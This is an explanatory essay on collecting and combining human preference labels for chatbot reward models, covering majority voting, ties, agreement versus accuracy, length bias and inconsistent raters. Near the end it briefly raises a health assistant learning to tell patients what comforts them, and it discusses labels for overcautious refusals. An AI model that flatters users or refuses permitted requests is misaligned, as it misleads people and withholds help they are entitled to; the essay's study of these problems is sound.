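Voting takes little effort and needs no meeting, but it hides whether a result was narrow or lopsided. *Swiss4Arg* (2026), a dataset of arguments in Switzerland's national languages, pooled labels from 12 people. When labeling passages as a claim, a premise or neither, they were unanimous on 29 percent of the labels. A majority decided another 68 percent, and an adjudicator settled the remaining ties. Someone with only the final labels couldn't distinguish an eleven-to-one vote from a seven-to-five vote.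 The project avoided this problem by also releasing all the original labels.

Prabhakaran and colleagues compared each person's labels with the majority label in several datasets to check whose views the majority label represents. When people labeled whether a text expresses disgust, 27 of 82 had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority. Some of them may have been careless, and disgust is probably rare, which lowers kappa. But kappa was also very low for more than 450 of the 1,481 people who labeled whether a text is positive.

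In that second dataset, average kappa with the majority was 0.42 for White labelers and 0.37 for Black labelers. The gap is statistically significant but small, since kappas within each group typically varied by about 0.26. Differences by gender and politics weren't significant. These figures support a much milder claim than the one in *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review that cites other research to argue that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective.

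The number of labels per item also matters. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) argues that a diverse pool of labelers isn't enough if only a few people see each item. Suppose 10 percent of labelers have a disability, and three random labelers judge each pair of answers. About 73 percent of pairs will have no disabled labeler, and only about 3 percent will have two or more. Disabled labelers could almost never outvote the others on an answer about disability, even if the pool were representative.

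Some projects replace a simple vote with a statistical model such as Dawid-Skene, which estimates how often each labeler makes mistakes. According to Xu and Jurgens, these models assume that each item has one true label. They therefore treat a consistent minority view as a pattern of errors.

#### Merged categories and new rules

Merging two categories removes the boundary that people disagreed about, but it also loses the distinction in all the cases where the boundary was clear. If a developer merged WORDY and OVERCAUTION, it could no longer tell a long disclaimer from a refusal. It's safer to keep collecting the detailed codes and merge them only in the analysis, where the team can undo the merge.

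A new rule settles future cases as well as the current one, and people can read it and object. However, it hides later changes in labelers' opinions. Suppose the developer in the tired user example adds a rule that referral comes first. If the share of labelers who prefer reassurance then rose from 30 to 60 percent, the labels wouldn't show it. The developer could detect the change by asking a small random group of labelers to judge without the rule.

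A rule that seems to clarify wording can also favor one side of a disagreement. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, give the example of a principle that asks for "a sense of brotherhood". Any precise definition of that phrase would favor some people's understanding over others'. Developers often can't tell beforehand whether they are fixing unclear wording or settling a real disagreement. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, say there is no established method for separating ambiguous content from unclear guidelines in judgments of whether one statement follows from another.

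#### A file of decided cases

Some teams record individual decisions as they make them. In *Psychological Distress during Ovarian Cancer Treatment*, the main researcher coded nurses' notes, discussed difficult cases with an expert on the coding system, and recorded the decisions and the reasons for them in a "Coding Decision Document". Later labelers can consult such a file when they meet a similar case.

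Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested this approach against written rules on two tasks. The tasks were deciding whether to keep or remove comments on three Reddit forums and rating, on behalf of two groups of people, how toxic social media posts were. Labelers in the rules condition saw the existing guidelines. Those in the precedents condition saw the 15 most similar past cases, marked the ones that applied, and then made their own decision. Software separately worked out a decision from the cases they had marked.

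The precedents helped in four of the five groups. The software's decisions matched the group's past decisions 16 to 23 percentage points more often than did the decisions of people who used the rules. With language models in place of people, the gain was 21 to 33 points. In the fifth group, a forum called AmItheAsshole, neither gain was statistically significant.

In those four groups, precedents worked only when they were binding. When Chen and Zhang instead counted the labelers' own decisions after reading the cases, the labelers did not do significantly better than with rules. AmItheAsshole was again the exception, and people there did better when they were free to depart from the precedents.

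The test somewhat favors precedents, because the past cases and the correct answers came from the same records. If a forum's moderators don't follow their own written rules, someone who applies those rules faithfully will get a low score. Precedents also reproduce any bias in the earlier decisions. The result is good evidence that a case file makes decisions consistent with past ones, but not that it makes them better.

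A case file needs a way to handle new kinds of cases. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a content moderation system with a library of 40,000 decided cases. The system finds the 16 cases closest to a new item and counts the labels of those that are similar enough as votes. If none are, it sends the item to a person. It always uses the cases' current labels, so changing those labels changes later decisions.

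A preference version would be harder to build, because two comparisons are similar only if their prompts and both of their answers are similar. It would probably work best for narrow problem codes. The understated dose limit, for example, could have gone into a case file before anyone was ready to write a general rule about it.

### Ways to keep disagreement

#### Ties and abstentions

The simplest way to keep some disagreement is to give labelers more options. "The answers are equally good" should be separate from "I can't decide", since only the first is a judgment of the answers.

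Developers then need to decide what to do with ties, because dropping them makes people's preferences look stronger than they are. Suppose 40 labelers prefer answer A, 20 prefer B and 40 call it a tie. If the developer drops the ties, A wins two thirds of the remaining votes, and the reward model's best-fitting score for A is ln 2, or about 0.69 points, higher than its score for B. If each tie counts as half a vote for each answer, A wins 60 percent and its lead falls to 0.41.

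For single labels, a project can keep every label that ties for the most votes. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) did this when five reviewers labeled types of manipulation in conversations.

#### Storing every label

Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend releasing individual labels because a dataset with only final labels hides all disagreement. Adding the share of votes for each label shows which items divided people, but not whether the same people were repeatedly in the minority. To see that, researchers need each person's labels, which can be anonymous. To learn what those people have in common, they also need background information such as age or race, which is harder to share responsibly.

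Stored labels can also help a developer understand why labelers chose them. Oesterling and colleagues built a list of 483 safety-related concepts, such as ammunition, and used software to mark which ones appear in each text. They then fitted a small model for each labeler that shows which concepts lead that labeler to call a text unsafe. When they tested the method on labels from language models, it predicted more than 80 percent of the labels correctly. It requires no extra work from labelers, so a developer could try it on labels it already has.

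#### Training on the distribution

A model can also learn from the full split of votes. If the developer in the tired user example keeps only the majority's choice, the reward model can always reduce its penalty by scoring the referral higher. If it trains on the 70-30 split instead, raising the referral's lead beyond 0.85 points increases the penalty.

This kind of training has worked in other language tasks. Jayaweera and Dorr cite a 2021 study in which models judged whether one statement follows from another. Models trained on the split in people's labels matched people's judgments better and also predicted the most common label better.

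For a chatbot, though, it is only a partial solution, because the next stage of training still favors the higher-scoring answer. A developer that wants to preserve both views has to change what it rewards, for instance by rewarding an answer that recommends a doctor in a reassuring way.

#### Separate models for groups

Another option is to predict what particular people or groups prefer. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) predicted individual ratings of texts. With the text alone, its predictions were off by 0.87 points on average. Adding the labelers' demographics reduced this error to 0.77. Adding only a labeler ID didn't help, perhaps because each person had labeled only about 20 texts.

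A developer could go further and train one reward model per group. It would then have to combine them, unless it gives different users different chatbots. Suppose 80 percent of users belong to group 1:

| | Group 1's score | Group 2's score | Weighted average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Answer B | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |

A developer that maximizes the average score picks A, while one that maximizes the worst-off group's score, as MaxMin-RLHF does, picks B. But this assumes that a 2 means the same thing in both groups. Adding 3 points to all of group 2's scores would fit its labels equally well and make A the winner under both rules. The developer first has to set a common baseline, for example by giving some reference answer a score of 0 in every group.

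Group models can also stereotype people. Xu and Jurgens warn that a person's group doesn't reliably predict the labels they give, and that demographic information adds little in some tasks. Prabhakaran and colleagues' figures likewise show far more variation within racial groups than between them.

### What pooling hides

*Hidden Consensus*, the study that asked Malaysian participants which chatbot answers were acceptable, looked at what happens when researchers reduce such judgments to a single winner. Chua and colleagues called the three answers to each prompt A, B and C:

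| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts where it was the single winner | 57 | 36 | 14 |
| Prompts where at least two of three people accepted it | 79 | 80 | 73 |
| Total acceptances | 212 | 220 | 193 |

The acceptances show that people liked A, B and C about equally, although A looks much better than C if only the winners are counted. For a prompt about using the Malay language in a private company, all three participants accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one about national identity. Training data that kept only the winners would have left out the second answer.

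The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. On 44 of the 107 prompts, two or more answers tied for first place, and Chua and colleagues needed an arbitrary way to choose between them. If ties went to whichever answer came first in the alphabet, that alone could explain why A led B even though B had more acceptances in total.

They also report that on 21 percent of prompts, all three participants accepted at least two answers, only slightly more than the 18 percent or so expected by chance. They didn't train a reward model either, so the study can't show how much pooling would change a chatbot.

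Its point about the forced-choice format is stronger. Participants accepted more than one answer 70 percent of the time, so forcing them to choose would often have recorded a preference they didn't have. Recruiting a more diverse group wouldn't fix this, because the loss happens when the developer combines the labels.

Losing an acceptable answer does little harm if everyone is happy with the practical advice the chatbot gives instead. It matters more when some people reject the winning answer, or when the chatbot gives the same side of a question millions of times. Sometimes a better answer would remove the conflict. For example, a chatbot asked when Malaysia became independent can explain both dates.

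### One standard or many

Some people think a developer should write down one standard and take responsibility for it. The best argument for this, from Röttger and colleagues, is that others can read, criticize and challenge a written standard, but not one that exists only as the average of thousands of private opinions. A company also needs to know what its product will do, and it can't let a vote among labelers decide how much acetaminophen is safe.

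Critics reply that a single standard imposes one group's values on everyone else. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge this risk, particularly if marginalized people have no part in writing the guidelines. They cite research showing that labelers who aren't Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If such labelers wrote a rule against "toxic language", it could penalize the dialect, and applying the rule perfectly would only penalize it more consistently. Chen and Zhang add that communities often have unwritten norms, so outsiders misjudge them even when they have the rules.

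Settling disagreements with a standard provides accountability only if people can see the standard, and most developers publish little of their labeling guidelines. Keeping every opinion still imposes values, because someone has to choose whom to ask and how to combine the answers. It is also expensive to do properly. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that collected toxicity ratings from 641 people, but for only 15 texts.

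Both sides have good reason to object to the common practice of giving labelers a vague instruction and taking the majority's choice. This also produces a single standard, but it is never written down, so nobody can examine it. A published rule is better even for people who dislike it, because they know what to argue against.

### Telling labelers which kind of question it is

A developer doesn't have to choose one approach for the whole project. It can settle questions of fact and safety and keep disagreement about taste. But labelers can't guess which is which, and the control group in the hate speech experiment shows what happens when the instructions are halfhearted. Guidelines for the painkiller question and some related ones could say this:

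| Question | Settle or keep | What the guidelines tell labelers | What the developer does about disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the figure lead someone to take too much? | Settle | Apply the definition of INCORRECT, even if you would have written it differently | Checks the package and corrects the label or the rule |
| Does the answer withhold safe information? | Settle | Apply the OVERCAUTION entry. If it doesn't cover the case, say so and don't guess | Decides the case, records it and considers a new rule |
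| Neither answer has a problem. Which explanation do you prefer? | Keep | There is no right answer. Choose for yourself or record a tie | Stores every label |
| Does this joke about doctors offend you? | Keep | Report your own reaction, not what you think the company wants | Stores every label and looks for groups that differ |

Chua and colleagues gave participants an instruction of the second kind, telling them that there was no single correct answer and that the researchers expected disagreement and wanted each person's own judgment.

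The order of the questions matters too. If labelers check for problems first, personal preference decides only between answers that meet the developer's standard.

The developer should also judge the two kinds of labels differently. It can set a minimum kappa for the questions it wants to settle. Röttger and colleagues say that agreement on the others measures how subjective the task is, not how good the data is, so a target would only encourage labelers to suppress their opinions. Those labels still need quality checks, because some people don't read the question. In a study by Kraus and Kroll on which questions call for a subjective answer, 6 of 86 participants failed a simple attention check.

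A developer may also later settle a disagreement it first chose to keep. Suppose labelers are split between long and short explanations, and the developer keeps both preferences at first but later decides that its chatbot should be brief. The guidelines should then tell labelers to favor brevity. The earlier labels are no longer suitable for training on length, but they still show how many people would have preferred the longer answer.

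## Why consistent labels can still be wrong

A developer that reaches its minimum kappa knows that its labelers give similar labels, but not whether those labels are right. Two labelers who always pick the longer answer will agree perfectly, but they will be right only as often as the longer answer is better. Researchers often treat consistency and correctness as nearly the same. For example, *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, states that the consistency of people's judgments determines the validity of a dataset.

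### How much agreement reveals about accuracy

Grimmer and colleagues worked out what agreement can show about accuracy. Suppose every item has one correct label, and two coders agree on a share *a* of the items. Where they agree, both can be right. Where they disagree, at most one can be right, so their average accuracy on those items is at most one half. Overall, their average accuracy is at most

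*a* × 1 + (1 − *a*) × ½ = (1 + *a*)/2

OpenAI's InstructGPT labelers agreed 73 percent of the time. At that rate, two labelers could be right at most 86.5 percent of the time on average, for example if one were always right and the other were right 73 percent of the time.

With only two options, the labelers' average accuracy also has a lower limit. One of them must be right whenever they disagree, so if both are wrong every time they agree, their average accuracy is (1 − *a*)/2, or 13.5 percent when *a*, their agreement rate, is 73 percent. With three or more options, both can be wrong even when they disagree, so the minimum is zero.

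Where the truth lies between 13.5 and 86.5 percent depends on how often the labelers are right when they agree:

| Of the 73 pairs in 100 on which they agree | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| They are right about all of them | 86.5% |
| They are wrong about 2 or 3, as we would expect if they make mistakes independently | 84% |
| They are wrong about 20, because both fall for the same misleading cue | 66.5% |
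| They are wrong about all of them | 13.5% |

To say more, a team has to assume something about its labelers' mistakes. Grimmer and colleagues assume that coders are right whenever they agree and that one of them is right whenever they disagree. This assumption, which they call the "Wisdom of the Coders", is optimistic, but less so than treating the labels as free of error. The second row of the table shows that independent mistakes lead to almost the same figure. The assumption fails badly only when labelers tend to make the same mistakes.

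Low agreement is stronger evidence that labels are bad than high agreement is that they are good. Two labelers who agree half the time can't be right more than 75 percent of the time on average. This limit applies only to questions with a correct answer.

### Allowing for the remaining errors

Grimmer and colleagues object to agreement thresholds because no level short of near-perfect agreement makes the remaining errors safe to ignore. They recommend reporting a range for the final result that accounts for those errors.

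One of their numerical examples can be adapted to a comparison of two chatbots. Suppose a new model gives the better answer in 70 of every 100 pairs. One labeler is right 80 percent of the time and another 90 percent, whichever model's answer is better. The first will report that the new model won 62 pairs, which is 80 percent of its 70 wins plus 20 percent of its 30 losses. The second will report 66. Their average is 64, and adding more labelers like them wouldn't correct the error, because their mistakes all move the result toward 50.

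If the team knew a labeler's accuracy, *e*, it could undo the damage:

true share = (reported share − (1 − *e*)) / (2*e* − 1)

For the first labeler, this is (0.62 − 0.2)/0.6, or 0.7. Teams rarely know *e*, but under the Wisdom of the Coders assumption, the two accuracies must add up to 1 + *a*. The method tries all the combinations that fit and reports the lowest and highest results. In this example *a* is 0.7, and the range shrinks with each added assumption:

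| Assumptions | Range for the new model's share of wins |
|---|---|
| Each labeler is right at least 65% of the time | 45–98% |
| Each is also equally accurate whichever model wins | 64–97% |
| Their average accuracy is also as high as their agreement allows | 70–76% |
| Correcting each labeler's figure must also give the same result | 70% |

The simple average of 64 percent is outside the third range. But most of that range's precision comes from its assumptions, and the second assumption is doubtful for preference labels. If the new model writes longer answers and labelers like length, they will be more accurate when its answer is the better one than when it is the worse one. In a simulation where accuracy differed between categories, the range contained the true figure only 65 percent of the time.

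The method also shows how little a small test can establish. Two coders agreed on 88 percent of 121 news articles, and each labeled 11 or 12 percent of the articles as about inequality. The corrected range for that share was 7 to 12 percent, but allowing for the small sample widened it to 0 to 19 percent.

Errors in human labels can also change which model looks best. Grimmer and colleagues tested this on a ranking of programs that classify the sentiment of short phrases. They replaced the human labels with simulated ones that matched the originals 80 percent of the time. The top program stayed first in only 77 percent of the simulations. Developers who choose a reward model or model rater by its score on human labels face the same uncertainty.

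### How pushing for agreement can make labels worse

The codes a text receives may be quite different from how ordinary readers, or the people who wrote it, would describe it. Krippendorff calls the match between codes and such descriptions semantic validity, and says it generally falls as reliability improves unless the team spends more on coding. For example, coders easily agree on who is good and who is bad in a television show, but agree much less on anything subtler. He bases this on long experience, not an experiment, and there are surely exceptions. A team that clarifies a vague definition, for instance, can improve both reliability and semantic validity.

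Consistent labels are more likely to be wrong when a team changes what it measures to make agreement easier. *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* (Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues, 2023) states that teams usually respond to low agreement by narrowing the instructions or dropping the category.

In one project, coders looked for conspiracy theories in readers' comments on news. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a reader of an Israeli news site asked whether it wasn't strange that doctors and nurses hadn't been infected and died. The comment hints at a hidden explanation without naming one. People often hint when they expect criticism, and only a tiny fraction of the comments referred to a conspiracy theory unambiguously. If coders counted only explicit references, they would agree easily but miss most of what the project was meant to study.

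Even a harmless-looking rule can add errors. The US politician Stacey Abrams wrote in 2020 that Donald Trump "will likely not win". Coders could record this as an unlikely win or a likely defeat. The team settled this with a rule that made it an unlikely win. But a tweet saying that Trump would likely lose would still count as a likely defeat, so the data would show a difference between two people who made the same prediction.

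Preference labeling has close equivalents. The examples in the last column are invented:

| Way to raise agreement | Content analysis | Preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Count only obvious signs | Only comments that spell out a conspiracy theory count | Only answers that say "I can't help with that" count as refusals, so evasive ones pass |
| Record one meaning of several | The slogan "It's the economy, stupid" counts as economics but not politics | An answer that is kind but misleading gets a label only for its tone |
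| Drop the hard cases | An unreliable category disappears from the study | Pairs that divide labelers disappear from the training data |

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the 291 of 821 judgments that expressed a strong preference, because slight preferences had proved less stable in its repeat test. Its reward model then predicted people's choices with 72.8 percent accuracy, compared with 59.6 percent for a language model acting as a judge. The comparison is fair because both were tested on the same pairs, but neither figure measures accuracy on the harder cases the paper dropped, which a chatbot still has to handle.

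#### Length as a shortcut

Labelers can also settle on a surface cue without any rule telling them to. Suppose two labelers read carefully, make independent mistakes and are right 84 percent of the time. They will agree on about 73 percent of pairs. If they get tired and both start picking the longer answer every time, their agreement will rise to 100 percent, but their accuracy will fall to 60 percent if the longer answer is better in 60 percent of pairs. Kappa won't reveal the problem, because it will be 1 if the longer answer comes first half the time.

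There is good evidence that length influences real labels, though the size of the effect varies. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several studies in which people tended to choose the longer answer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI answers with what they rated highly. Length was more strongly associated with the ratings than any other feature, although the survey hadn't asked about it. But in the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2 percent.

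A preference for longer answers isn't necessarily a mistake, since they can be more complete. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, notes that a bias toward certain styles is hard to separate from a real preference. Some users may not read both answers before voting.

Correcting for length can also backfire. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which two such corrections made reward models worse at predicting preferences overall and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people had good reason to want a longer answer. The paper itself argues that reducing one bias in a reward model tends to push training toward others.

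#### When model raters agree with one another

Model raters can share a mistake too. *NepPlural* (2026) had three language models assign personas to Nepali comments about migration. When the models had to choose a persona for each comment, they agreed with one another, but their labels scored only about 0.5 against human labels, where 1 is perfect and a native speaker scored 0.75. The models scored 0.83 to 0.86 on comments to which people had also given a persona, but they wrongly assigned personas to comments where people saw none.

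### Labels with no preference behind them

Labelers may also have no opinion to record, not even a poor one. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that this happens often. It calls for developers to check whether labels express preferences at all before working out how to combine them.

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's survey answers to the same political question changed almost at random between interviews. They seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Other people form an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out. They may choose differently, for example, when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate".

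Labelers can consistently judge something other than what the researcher meant. One labeler may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as practical.

#### Forty-four pairs of ratings

PRISM is a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where the same person had rated exactly the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, and sorted them by likely cause:

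| Likely cause | Cases | Example | The same person's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Misreading or confusion about the task | 4 | An answer that only repeats the user's words | 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | Agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

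The 44 cases are too few to show how common each cause is. Each case is a pair of ratings, so the greeting alone may account for three of them. The cases also include only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how often people rate an answer the same way twice.

The researchers acknowledge that the causes are their own interpretations. They classified all 18 cases about greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes, and they take the strong link between content and cause as support for their scheme. But they partly used the content to decide the cause, so some link was inevitable. Only four cases involved the ethical and political questions that worry them most.

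#### Similar prompts, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues also counted how often people gave scores at least 15 points apart to similar items. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent), a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were.

Both figures probably overstate the problem. In 70 of the 136 PRISM cases, the prompts matched but the answers didn't, so the person may have liked one answer better. The PluriHarms figure comes from 100 people's ratings of just seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful. About 106 of the 240 differences went in the direction the researchers expected, by the definitions in their appendix.

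The other three PluriHarms pairs are a better test, because the researchers judged the two prompts equivalent. In 17 percent of those comparisons, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown. A typical labeler was much more consistent, and in 71 percent of the comparisons the two scores were within 15 points of each other.

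#### When removing labelers changes the result

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the more inconsistent labelers, the majority judgment of harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. To measure inconsistency, they grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm, and divided the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the variance of equally large random groups of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings varied about as much within the theme as in the random groups.

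Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of labelers rated prompts as more harmful than the other half did, by 13 points on average. They then simulated majority votes with five labelers at a time. If inconsistent labelers are also more lenient, their errors won't cancel out, and a developer that weights all labelers equally will train a more permissive model.

However, their measure doesn't compare two ratings of the same item. Someone who rates every self-harm prompt near 100 will look consistent, while someone who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones may look inconsistent. Removing the second person could make the labels worse and could also remove a real difference in values.

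The flips are hard to interpret too. Ghafouri and colleagues report in the appendix that 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half of labelers voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but they don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6 percent. Dropping half of the labelers at random would also flip some close votes, and they give no figure for that. The result shows that the choice of labelers matters, but it doesn't show that the consistent ones are right. They say it is an open question whether filtering labelers this way would improve a reward model.

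#### Objections and replies

| Objection | Ghafouri and colleagues' reply | How convincing it is |
|---|---|---|
| Better statistical models can handle noisy labels | A missing opinion and one that depends on wording need different treatment, and the errors lean in one direction | Fairly. A model can give a meaningless label less weight, but can't recover an opinion that nobody had |
| Errors average out over many labels | Systematic errors don't | Right in principle, but they didn't train a model to measure the harm |
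| The labelers were careless | Inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and it varies with wording and content | Partly. Someone can pass a check and still rate a greeting carelessly |
| Checks cost too much | Repeating a small share of items is cheap | Yes |
| Human preferences will matter less as developers train models on tasks with checkable answers | Developers still need them for safety, personalization and evaluation | Yes, for now |
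| The problem may be rare or harmless in practice | They agree that this is unknown | It is the main weakness of the paper |

Some existing methods work as the first objection describes. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each labeler's reliability and infers a hidden true label, much like the Dawid-Skene model. Such methods can help with random mistakes, but if they measure reliability by agreement between labelers, they will rate labelers who share a shortcut as reliable.

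### Checks that agreement can't replace

A developer needs several checks because each one misses some kinds of bad label. The table considers three labelers with different problems:

| Check | Answers at random | Always picks the longer answer | Reads "helpful" as "reassuring" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with others | Finds it | Misses it if others do the same | Misses it if others do the same |
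| Repeated items | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Reworded items | Finds it | Finds it if the test includes padded answers | Misses it |
| Interviews | May find it | May miss it, because people don't always notice their own habits | Finds it |
| Expert review | Finds it | Finds it when the longer answer is worse | Finds it if the experts apply the developer's definition |
| What users later value | Finds it with enough data | Finds it if length doesn't help users | Finds it if reassurance doesn't help users |

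#### Repeated and reworded items

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each labeler's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and preferably in a different session. At $0.50 per label, repeating 5 percent of 10,000 labels costs $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to catch someone who answers at random but too few for finer comparisons. With 20 repeats, a labeler who is consistent 80 percent of the time could easily score anywhere from 60 to 95 percent.

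A reworded item should change the wording but not the question. For example, "Is this response helpful?" can be reworded as "Does this response assist the user effectively?", but changing "Is this response accurate?" to "Is this response accurate and complete?" adds a requirement. The test needs no extra labels if different labelers see each version, though the developer should assign the versions at random.

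Developers can also check what labelers reward by changing the answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) does this with preference models. For example, it pads a concise answer with redundant phrases and keeps its other meaningful features the same. The same test would work for people. If labelers prefer the padded version, they can't be rewarding completeness, because the padding adds no information.

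#### Interviews and expert review

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 labelers about how they understand the criteria. A developer could show each of them the tired user's two answers and ask what "helpful" would mean there. It could also look for items that get different ratings from groups that otherwise rate alike, which may mean that the groups read the question differently. These checks are part of the most expensive of the three plans Ghafouri and colleagues propose, which adds at least 50 percent to the cost of labeling. They recommend that plan for high-stakes uses and for datasets that many people will rely on.

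Experts can check labels for errors that ordinary labelers share, such as overlooking a wrong dose in a confident answer. They should work from the written rules without seeing the existing labels. Experts can make mistakes too.

Sometimes the best expert is the person who wrote the text. Krippendorff describes showing writers the codes given to their texts and asking whether the codes represented what they had written. Very often, the codes had nothing to do with what the writers had in mind. For a chatbot, the equivalent is to ask the user who wrote the prompt.

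*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared users' preferences with those of model raters on answers that drew on a user's personal information. Under ordinary instructions, users preferred the personalized answer 39 percent of the time, preferred the impersonal one 42 percent of the time, and otherwise rated the two about equal. Model raters chose the personalized answer much more often than users did, even though they could see the same personal information. Even if those raters had agreed with one another, the developer would have learned little from them about what users wanted.

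#### What users later value

Users can also be wrong about what will help them. Ghafouri and colleagues worry that a health assistant could learn to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. They list predicting people's actual choices as a sign of a genuine preference, but their experiments don't test for it.

A developer could use the tired user's question to test whether labelers prefer the more useful answer. If a doctor considers both the referral and the reassurance safe, the developer could randomly give similar users one or the other, then ask them two weeks later what they did and whether the answer had helped. If the answers labelers preferred were no more useful, the labels probably captured a first impression.

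The follow-up questions need care, because a user's satisfaction can have the same biases as a labeler's preference. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that people favor answers that match their existing beliefs, and a user who got such an answer might still be pleased with it two weeks later. It would be more informative to ask whether the user saw a doctor, what the doctor found, and whether the tiredness went away.

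## How much detail helps human labelers and models that label

The OVERCAUTION entry that replaced the three-word instruction "Avoid unnecessary caution" has three conditions, four exclusions and two borderline pairs, and it still needed a correction for understated dose limits. If a developer adds a rule for every gap it finds, labelers will eventually have more text than they can remember. A model rater can take in all of the text at once but may not apply all of it.

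### Short instructions and simple questions

People can do well with short instructions if the questions are simple. Benoit and colleagues, who blamed much of the Manifesto Project's unreliability on its 56 categories, wanted anonymous online workers to code party manifestos. They decided that nobody could explain that many categories clearly enough to untrained people around the world, so they asked two questions about each sentence instead. The first was whether the sentence was about economic policy, social policy or neither. If it was about one of them, the second was where it fell on a five-point scale, from left to right for economic policy or from liberal to conservative for social policy.

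The test used 18,263 sentences from 18 British manifestos that the three main parties published for the elections from 1987 to 2010. Political science faculty and graduate students made about seven judgments per sentence. Then 1,488 workers in 49 countries made 215,107 judgments, using the same definitions and examples as the experts. The workers saw sentences in random order, with two sentences of context on either side and nothing to identify the manifesto.

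For whole manifestos, the workers' average scores came close to the experts', with agreement of 0.95 for economic policy and 0.84 for social policy on a measure where 1 is perfect. Five workers per sentence were enough for a fairly stable score, and about 15 matched the precision of the expert panel. In a second project, workers coded eight parties' statements on immigration in five hours for $360. Their scores correlated at 0.96 with an independent survey of experts, and repeating the coding two months later gave nearly the same results.

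Experts agreed much less on individual sentences. Six experts coded the manifestos from 1987 and 1997, and all six agreed on the policy area of only 35 percent of the sentences. The published counts imply that two experts agreed 68 percent of the time, for a kappa of about 0.46. (Benoit and colleagues report a kappa of 0.93, which may cover only the choice between economic and social policy.) The manifesto scores were still good because each one averaged thousands of judgments, so random mistakes mostly canceled out. A developer that needs the right label on each medical question can't count on having that many judgments to average for each one.

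Quality control also helped. Workers had to code 8 of 10 test sentences correctly before they could start. About a tenth of the later sentences were hidden tests, and workers lost the job if their accuracy on these fell below 80 percent. In earlier experiments by one member of the team, a screening test improved the results substantially, but making a suitable test harder brought no further gain.

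The two questions also record much less than 56 categories. Benoit and colleagues accepted this because most people who use manifesto data only want a party's position on a few broad dimensions. Similarly, if training will use only the winner of each pair, a developer could ask most labelers only to pick the winner, and collect detailed problem codes on a random sample to find out where the guidelines fail.

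### Categories, memory and training

The number of distinctions seems to strain people more than the number of words. With 3 categories there are 3 pairs that a coder could confuse, and with 56 there are 1,540. Most pairs are easy to tell apart, but coders have to remember which ones aren't. MacQueen and colleagues, who published the six-part entry format, advise teams with more than about 40 codes to code in stages.

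A lot of detail can work well for a single category. In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines produced far more agreement than a short definition. This is the most direct test of detail for human labelers, because the posts and the question stayed the same. It doesn't show what would happen with dozens of codes.

Crowd workers did worse in a more recent study. Nakamura and colleagues gave 165 of them the codebooks from their political science tasks, and each worker labeled 20 texts for one yes-or-no category. The workers agreed with the three PhD students much less than recent language models did. The researchers had predicted this because crowd workers have less incentive to pay attention. The work was also harder than usual, because half of the texts were ones the models had disagreed on most.

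Training can ease some of the strain on memory, but it takes time. The two students who coded newspaper stories about herbal remedies worked together for two weeks first. A developer that changes its guidelines every week can't retrain everyone for that long. It could instead divide the codes between two groups of labelers, with one looking for INCORRECT and NO WARNING and the other for OVERCAUTION and WORDY. Each group would have only two definitions to remember, but the developer would have to pay for each answer to be read twice.

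### How much detail models can use

Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, varied the amount of detail for four models on three tasks from experimental economics. In one task, the models decided whether a player's message contained a promise. In the other two, which used a voting game and a set of coordination games, they judged how many steps of strategic reasoning a message showed. The shortest instructions had one line on the categories, while the full codebooks ran to between 1,000 and 1,500 words. These are the percentages of messages on which two of the models, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Alibaba's small Qwen 3.5 9B, matched the human label:

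| Model and task | One line | Full codebook | Full codebook and its examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, promises | 73% | 74% | 88% |
| GPT 5.4, strategy in voting | 47% | 81% | 84% |
| GPT 5.4, strategy in coordination games | 50% | 81% | 82% |
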